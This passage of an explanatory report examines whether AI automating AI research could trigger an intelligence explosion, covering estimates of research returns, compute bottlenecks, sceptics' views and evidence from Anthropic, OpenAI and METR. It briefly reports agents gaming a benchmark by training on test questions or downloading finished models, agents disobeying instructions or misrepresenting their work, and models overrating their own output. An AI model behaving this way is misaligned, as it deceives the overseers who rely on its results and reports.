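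r ≈ 21.5 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 5.

People did the research behind chip progress, and better chips didn't produce more people, so progress didn't explode. The figure is somewhat too high to use here, since Bloom's team counted spending on equipment as well as staff, and Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower for labour alone. Still, falling research productivity alone doesn't rule out an explosion, because the outcome also depends on how quickly productivity falls in AI.

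### Estimates of r for AI

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. For each field, they took an existing estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given result had fallen. They used the number of papers as a stand-in for research effort, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors. They worked out which values of r would fit both trends. For example, if the number of papers doubled every two years while the compute needed halved every year, r would be about 2.

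Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in those fields.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. For instance, language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision research, so some of the work behind language models is counted under computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

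A more serious problem is that compute grew very quickly over the same years, and some of the apparent software progress may have been possible only because researchers had more chips. Chan and colleagues say this would make r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips. If growing compute was responsible for half of the measured doublings in efficiency, an r of 1.9 would really be 0.95. But most estimates leave out improvements companies make to a model after its main training run, and including them could raise r.

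Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate for language models, this time from OpenAI's resources between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They weighted these by their shares of research spending, roughly two thirds for compute and one third for staff, which means that research inputs as a whole grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold, so

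r ≈ ln 3 ÷ ln 3.2 ≈ 0.95.

This result depends heavily on the threefold figure. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for leading models that range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the main stage of training and others cover everything. The value of r would be about 0.8 at 2.5-fold and about 2 at tenfold.

### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

All of these estimates come from periods when staff and compute grew together, but in an explosion labour would grow alone. Under a standard assumption in economics, increasing labour alone by 1% would raise research effort by about a third of 1%, because staff account for about a third of research spending. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide every estimate of r by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, too low for the loop to speed up on its own. Even the top of the interval for language models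 falls to 1.07.

But better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, as Eth and Davidson note. If a company needs half as much compute to train a given model, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality with the same chips. Labour and experiments would then grow together, as they did in the past, so there would be no need to divide r by three.

This reply fails if the important experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. The company puts as much compute as it can spare into those runs, however efficient its software is. More efficient software would then produce a better model with the same compute, but it wouldn't let the company run more experiments at that scale.

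Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used AI companies' past spending to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily companies replace labour with compute when prices change. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like drivers and vans at a delivery company, where extra drivers soon have nothing to do if the company never buys another van.

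Whitfill and Wu gathered 2014–2024 data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and analysed them in two ways.

They first assumed that research needs labour and raw compute. This gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that when the price of compute halved relative to wages, companies used about six times as much of it per researcher. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, and an explosion would be possible if r was above 1.

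They then assumed that research needs labour and experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, which gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The answers conflict because one analysis uses the price of computation and the other uses the price of an experiment at the scale of the largest models. Computation became much cheaper over the decade, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when something cheap can replace what they used to buy. But the largest models grew faster than computation got cheaper, so experiments at that scale became more expensive. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which is how people respond to a rising price when they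 can't manage without something.

Neither result is solid, because Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research compute. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second analysis, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% into experiments.

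If labour and compute are complements, the effect of adding research labour depends heavily on how far σ is below 1. Weighting the two inputs equally, the table shows how much total research effort would grow if a company multiplied its research labour and kept its experimental compute fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 330 times | no limit |
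| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case equivalent to a σ of 0.83, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

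A limit like this rules out self-sustaining acceleration, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible. A short intelligence explosion is still possible. Suppose unlimited labour made progress 32 times as fast overnight, and the pace then halved each time software quality doubled, because ideas were getting harder to find. A doubling that now takes 4.5 months would take about four days at first. The fifth would take about ten weeks, and progress would then be back to its present speed. By that point the company would have made nearly two years of progress, at today's pace, in a little over four months. With a σ of 0.5, progress would never go more than twice as fast as it does now.

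A company could also learn more from the compute it has. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-sized one, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this wouldn't change the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments, the number of useful experiments would keep growing and compute would limit progress less.

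### Gains that depend on scale

Small experiments may miss the most important ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most innovations made less than a twofold difference. Together, the innovations made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as one with an older design, although multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7.

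Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes. As compute increased, the LSTM, an older design, fell further behind the transformer, which replaced it. Extending these trends to the scale of 2023, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to the transformer accounted for 352-fold of this, and a better balance between model size and training data for another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the doublings in the total gain. At the scale of a small experiment, the total gain over the decade may have been only about 20-fold.

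So companies needed growing compute to get the full benefit of better algorithms. A company that had invented the transformer but never bought more chips would have gained far less from it. If future ideas work the same way, progress in algorithms would slow once compute stopped growing, and estimates of r based on past data would be too high.

This is a long extrapolation, though. Their largest models had 29 million parameters (the numbers set during training), and they projected the results to training runs of more than 10^22 operations. Their study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out later gains from training models to reason.

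Even if they are right, the finding is only a limited obstacle to an explosion. An automated AI company would start with an enormous stock of chips, so it could immediately use any idea that works at that scale. It would lack only the ideas that need still more compute. Gundlach and colleagues also estimated the transformer's advantage at large scale from experiments on tiny models. If that method is reliable, automated researchers could use it too, and if it isn't, we have less reason to believe that the gains depend on scale.

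However, Gundlach and colleagues already knew that the transformer worked. Automated researchers would have to pick the next such idea from thousands of candidates, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that some good ideas might even make small models worse.

### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

AI companies could also run short of data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies already get around this limit by having a model attempt many problems and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check. Much AI research suits this method, because an agent can change a program and measure whether training became more efficient. In biology, feedback comes from slow, expensive experiments. A data shortage is therefore a better reason to expect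 a narrow acceleration than to expect none.

Some research tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that better technology both lets AI do more research with each unit of compute and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. By Amdahl's law, running copies of the same AI on less compute won't be enough to keep the loop accelerating, because people would still do the remaining tasks at human speed. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

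Long training runs could also slow the loop, though Eth and Davidson reply that better software could shorten them. With software eight times as efficient, a company could train an equally capable model in 11 days instead of 90. But if it wants the next model to be much more capable, it has to use some of the extra efficiency for that, so the run will take longer than 11 days. Ord showed that a minimum time between generations prevents infinite progress but still allows a very fast acceleration.

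### The sceptics' case

Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers the claim extraordinary and thinks it needs much stronger evidence than a demonstration that it is physically possible. Growing research difficulty would compound over many rounds of self-improvement and severely slow progress. A single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. Physical limits eventually stop every kind of rapid growth, and the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

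Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, considers what would happen if machine design followed the same pattern. If an AI's rate of improvement rose only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

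Thorstad also thinks that the best-known defences of the intelligence explosion are weak. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy ideas were still plentiful. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer.

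These criticisms of Chalmers seem right. The argument from performance is less convincing, because it depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The economic models also require only that r is above 1, not that intelligence grows exponentially on any particular scale.

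Thorstad also argues against a much more ambitious claim than most takeover stories need, and accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". An explosion that packed three years of progress into three months and then stopped would be consistent with this argument, and it could still leave a company with systems that its staff didn't know how to control.

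The technology writer Ramez Naam relies more on recent data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, but calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that AI companies already need exponentially more resources to maintain the current pace of progress. They may even need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

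Naam refers to Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own rough calculation puts the loop closer to the threshold than Naam's estimate does. They calculate that each point of AI capability raises research productivity by 9%. The threshold is 15%, so the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger to reach it. If we keep the rest of their numbers, Naam's estimate implies a gain of only 1.5% to 3% per point. Better AI would then have increased total research effort by between 25% and 60% from early 2025 to mid-2026. That is believable, because the 9% figure is probably too high.

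But both estimates describe research in which people still do much of the work, and the loop should get stronger as they do less of it. If AI does its share of the work instantly, raising that share from 50% to 60% makes research 25% faster, while raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the speed. A weak feedback loop in 2026 is good evidence that an explosion hadn't begun, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could change the conclusion.

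### An experiment that would separate the views

The main disagreement is about what a company would gain from having far more researchers but no more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, which is the cheapest way to investigate. But the most important case is having a thousand times as many researchers, and managers could only guess about that because they have never experienced it.

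An experiment would be better. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour as well, and using AI agents instead of people to keep the cost down.

A company could combine these ideas by giving four groups of agents the same research problem. The first group would have an ordinary number of agents and an ordinary amount of compute, the second a thousand times as many agents, the third much more compute, and the fourth both. The company would then test each group's best ideas on a full-sized model. If labour can replace compute, the group with only extra agents should do far better than the ordinary group. If it can't, that group should do hardly any better, while the group with extra agents and extra compute pulls ahead.

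The experiment needs a very large increase in labour to distinguish between these values of σ. In the table above, ten times as much labour produces 3.2 times the research effort when σ is 1 and 2.8 times when it is 0.83, a difference the experiment could easily miss. With a thousand times as much labour, the figures are 32 and 10. A company could not hire that many people for a trial, but it could run that many agents for a short time.

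The results could still mislead, because a thousand copies of one model might all have the same few ideas. That would look like a shortage of compute even if there were plenty. The company could check for this by comparing the two groups with extra compute. If adding agents made no difference there either, the agents would probably be the problem.

This experiment would measure how well labour replaces compute, but it wouldn't show how quickly ideas run out. To measure that, the company would have to keep its compute fixed for several rounds, start each round with the software from the previous one, and record how much more labour each doubling took. Ho and Whitfill note that testing ideas at full scale takes enough compute for a leading training run, so very few organisations could do it.

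## How much AI research do AI systems already do?

Most of these calculations describe a company in which AI does all the research. No company had reached that point by late 2026. At the leading companies, AI wrote most of the code, finished a growing share of whole tasks, and made few of the decisions about what to work on. The companies produced much of this evidence themselves, and each defined success differently.

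### Code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code also goes into work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic wouldn't have done this work without Claude, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's usual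 work.

Writing code is also only one part of research. If it takes 40% of a project's time, doing it eight times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.5 times as fast.

Anthropic's researchers thought they were gaining more than that. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, the median estimate was a fourfold gain from working with Claude Mythos Preview compared with working without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

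### Whole tasks

A more informative measure is how often AI can take a task from a general instruction to a finished result. Anthropic publishes an index of this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

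The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains how the index works. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while people supervise. The index gives more weight to tasks that people spend longer on, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

So the 26% figure doesn't mean that people had stopped working on a quarter of the research. The cut-off may also make the change look more sudden than it was. If Claude went from doing 40% of every task to doing 60%, the index would jump from zero to 100%. And because the index weights tasks by time, an hour spent repairing a data pipeline counts as much as an hour spent choosing next year's research programme. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures like these.

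Anthropic tracked how often Claude's coding agent succeeded at the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it. The success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and counted a session as a success only if the agent had clearly done the job without needing correction. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two or three days a person would have needed. The problem was open-ended because nobody knew the cause, but success was easy to check because the crashes would stop.

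OpenAI announced in September that it had met its year-old goal of building an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company used an AI classifier to judge which of the tasks researchers had delegated to agents were successful, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. This may make the agents look more capable than they are, since they probably struggle most with research that has no clear outcome. Even so, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

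In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) gave success rates for agents working without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the main results. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The type of work mattered more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing the code that runs models for users.

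OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which could in principle explain the whole rise. For example, if agents always succeed at 80% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, increasing the share of routine tasks from a fifth to a half raises the overall success rate from 24% to 45%, even though the agents haven't improved. But OpenAI's September report found that researchers delegated longer and higher-level work over the year, which would lower the success rate. The agents probably did improve, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

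### Choosing what to try next

Choosing which experiment to run is a different skill from running it well. To test how well models choose, Anthropic went through sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

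The test used moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In 127 other cases where the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose badly at one decision in five, a model with those two scores would have the better idea about 29% of the time overall. It could still be a useful second opinion if the researcher could recognise its good suggestions. The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to guess how the model's would have.

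Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI has, in some situations, predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed. They also mention an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. These skills matter to the dispute over whether a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion. An AI that could reliably tell which ideas were worth testing would need fewer experiments, so a fixed stock of chips would limit it less. But an AI that is good at judging ideas may still be poor at deciding which questions are worth answering.

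OpenAI staff gave a mixed account in interviews for the November report, according to The Rundown AI. They criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that were discussed in the interviews. But they also said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in coming up with ideas.

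### Tests from outside the companies

The best-known independent measure is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, has an AI attempt them, and finds the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two years later. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November 2026 update puts the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

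A horizon of a week doesn't mean an AI can do any job that takes a person a week. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post about an earlier version of the test, points out that it covered only coding, a skill AI companies have worked especially hard to improve. METR has also struggled to keep its tasks long enough. The original estimates relied mostly on tasks that took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The November update added much longer ones, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still warns that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

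Revising the set of tasks can noticeably change the results. When METR did so in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR (2026) reported at the time that its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 had dropped from 109 days to 89.

The human times are also uncertain. A pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact and ignores those who failed. Correcting for this and similar problems changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves are less certain. If METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from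 17 to 92 hours. At the present rate of growth, an error of that size equals only about four months of progress.

Growth in AI time horizons is more impressive at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI than the shorter ones. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models' horizons passed through this easier range in the year after March 2024, so part of the rapid growth in that period may reflect the choice of tasks.

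METR also tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The model did substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it did so well at speeding up the training of a small language model on a limited budget. METR (2026) was uncertain about the broader picture but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

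*PostTrainBench* (March 2026) tests a larger piece of the work. It gives an agent ten hours on a single chip to raise the score, on a particular benchmark, of a language model that has had only its first stage of training. The best agent averaged 23%, against 51% for the finished versions that the models' developers released. On a test of calling software functions, however, one agent reached 89% with a model whose official version scored 67%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model instead of training the one they were given. Much stronger agents have appeared since, so the scores are probably out of date, but they show that an agent can beat a company's research team on a narrow target while doing worse overall.

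In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

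The models also rated their own output above better work by people. AI models did much of the grading behind the companies' figures, which is a reason to treat those figures with some care.

### Why the results differ so much

AI does best where a computer can score the result. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. The model can rewrite and time the code any number of times. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and doesn't show how much faster real training would go.

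A benchmark score can also leave out much of what people want. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a real bug report and checks its repair with the software project's own automatic tests. METR asked people who maintain such projects to review repairs that had passed, and they would have rejected about half. The comparison is a little harsh, since a human programmer would normally get comments and a chance to revise. Still, predicting how much finished work agents would deliver from the test scores alone could overestimate it by a factor of two.

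Clear scoring is only part of the explanation, however. OpenAI's agents did badly at writing the code that runs its models, even though such code is easy to test for correctness and speed.

Reliability accounts for some of the rest. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. If a program can check the answers, ten attempts give it a 97% chance of getting at least one that works. If nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, the extra attempts don't help. Long projects make this worse, because each stage builds on the one before. An agent that completes 46% of tasks unaided would complete five in a row only about 2% of the time, if its failures were independent. With a person checking each stage, the same agent could be very useful.

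But then the person's time becomes the limit. In October, the average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 working days every day. If specifying and checking each of those days of work took half an hour, the researcher would spend nearly three hours a day on it, and 16 days of agent work would fill the researcher's whole working day. Checking can also continue after publication. OpenAI published a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

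By Amdahl's law, the slowest remaining task limits the overall speedup, which helps explain why estimates of the overall benefit are much smaller than a 52-fold gain on a benchmark or an eightfold gain in code. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents. If six people with agents get as much done as ten without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. The question was hypothetical, and a team would presumably give up its least productive members first, which would make the true gain smaller. METR's estimate for progress at Anthropic on clearly defined tasks is similar, at 1.9 times the historical rate, though it measures something different.

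### What people still do

OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Its staff set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This probably understates the agents' part in planning, because OpenAI measured output by the amount of text, and a decision to drop a project takes far less text than the code for one.

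People also help agents when they get stuck. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Agents also sometimes disobey instructions or misrepresent what they have done, so someone has to check for both. Routine troubleshooting, however, has mostly shifted from people to agents. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but fewer researchers came in 2026, and one team has stopped its sessions to work on other improvements.

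People still do some research tasks, such as picking out the findings that matter, because AI does them badly. In other cases, people have kept the final say even though AI could proceed without them. Anthropic describes Claude diagnosing a broken pipeline, repairing it, testing the repair, and then asking an engineer whether to deploy it. A company in a hurry could remove that approval step without waiting for a better model.

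## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

A company could hand more and more of its research to AI without improving its models any faster. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal records to find out whether the company's models were improving faster. It concluded that Anthropic was improving them about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Outsiders can partly check the claim about speed, but the claim about AI's role depends mostly on evidence that Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish.

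### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they neither asked to try those models nor got the chance.

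METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact anything that wasn't already public. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

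### Nearly two years of progress in one

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also tried different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the test tasks. These matter because how much a model has improved when it goes from, say, 80% to 95% on a benchmark depends on how hard the last few questions are. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across these alternative analyses, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

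When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Both estimates could also be right, since one company can speed up while others don't.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had during the earlier period, but said that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. The estimate applies only to tasks with clear criteria for success, and METR was unsure how far the gains carry over to messier work.

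### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. The 80% applies only to the extra progress, so if Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI accounts for 80% of the additional 0.9, or about 0.7. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

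METR distinguished between what started the acceleration and what was sustaining it a year later. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible.

The interviews gave some support to the idea that AI was now the main cause. One researcher told METR that setting up an experiment used to take a day or two, so staff never ran some of them, and that with AI they now tested many more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup was due to AI. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers reported "signs of life". The acceleration METR describes therefore comes mainly from people working with AI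 rather than from AI working alone.

None of this evidence is enough to support the 80% figure. METR's main reasons are in the redacted material, which includes its estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Readers can examine the index scores and dispute the slope, but they can't check why METR thinks AI caused the speedup. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check its reasons for that either.

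Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. At least one redaction covers a rival explanation. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that the published version gives one Anthropic researcher's favoured interpretation only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

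Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". If the redacted details would help competitors go faster, Anthropic has a safety reason to withhold them as well as a commercial one. But withholding them leaves the public relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR says.

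### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

A doubling of overall progress may imply a much larger effect on the people doing the research. Ajeya Cotra argued this the day after the assessment came out. She works at METR but took no part in the project and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Her argument, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), has three steps.

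**From overall progress to algorithms.** Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of two things: the compute that goes into training it, and the algorithmic improvements that make each unit of compute go further. If training compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to account for all of the acceleration. Suppose that compute and algorithms normally contribute half of progress each. To double the total, algorithms have to contribute three halves instead of one half, which means improving three times as fast. In general,

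speed-up in algorithms = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) ÷ (algorithms' normal share of progress).

Cotra gets about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

**From algorithms to labour.** Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so making them faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Cotra gives labour and experimental compute equal weight in a standard economic formula, so with compute fixed, research effort grows with the square root of labour. Tripling research effort then takes nine times the labour, and her range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9. This step also assumes that doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress, which may overstate the gain if researchers duplicate each other's work.

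Faster progress uses up the easier ideas faster. Human staff is growing at roughly its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that today, several months after the acceleration began, the uplift from AI has to be about tenfold.

The table shows how changing one assumption affects the result of the first two steps. The first row uses a twofold overall speed-up and equal weights at both steps.

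| Assumption that changes | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times | 9 times |
| Algorithms normally supply two thirds of progress | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Overall speed-up from AI is 1.7 | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| Overall speed-up from AI is 1.4 | 1.8 times | 3 times |
| Overall speed-up from AI is 3 | 5 times | 25 times |
| Labour counts for two thirds of research effort | 3 times | 5 times |
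| Labour counts for one third of research effort | 3 times | 27 times |

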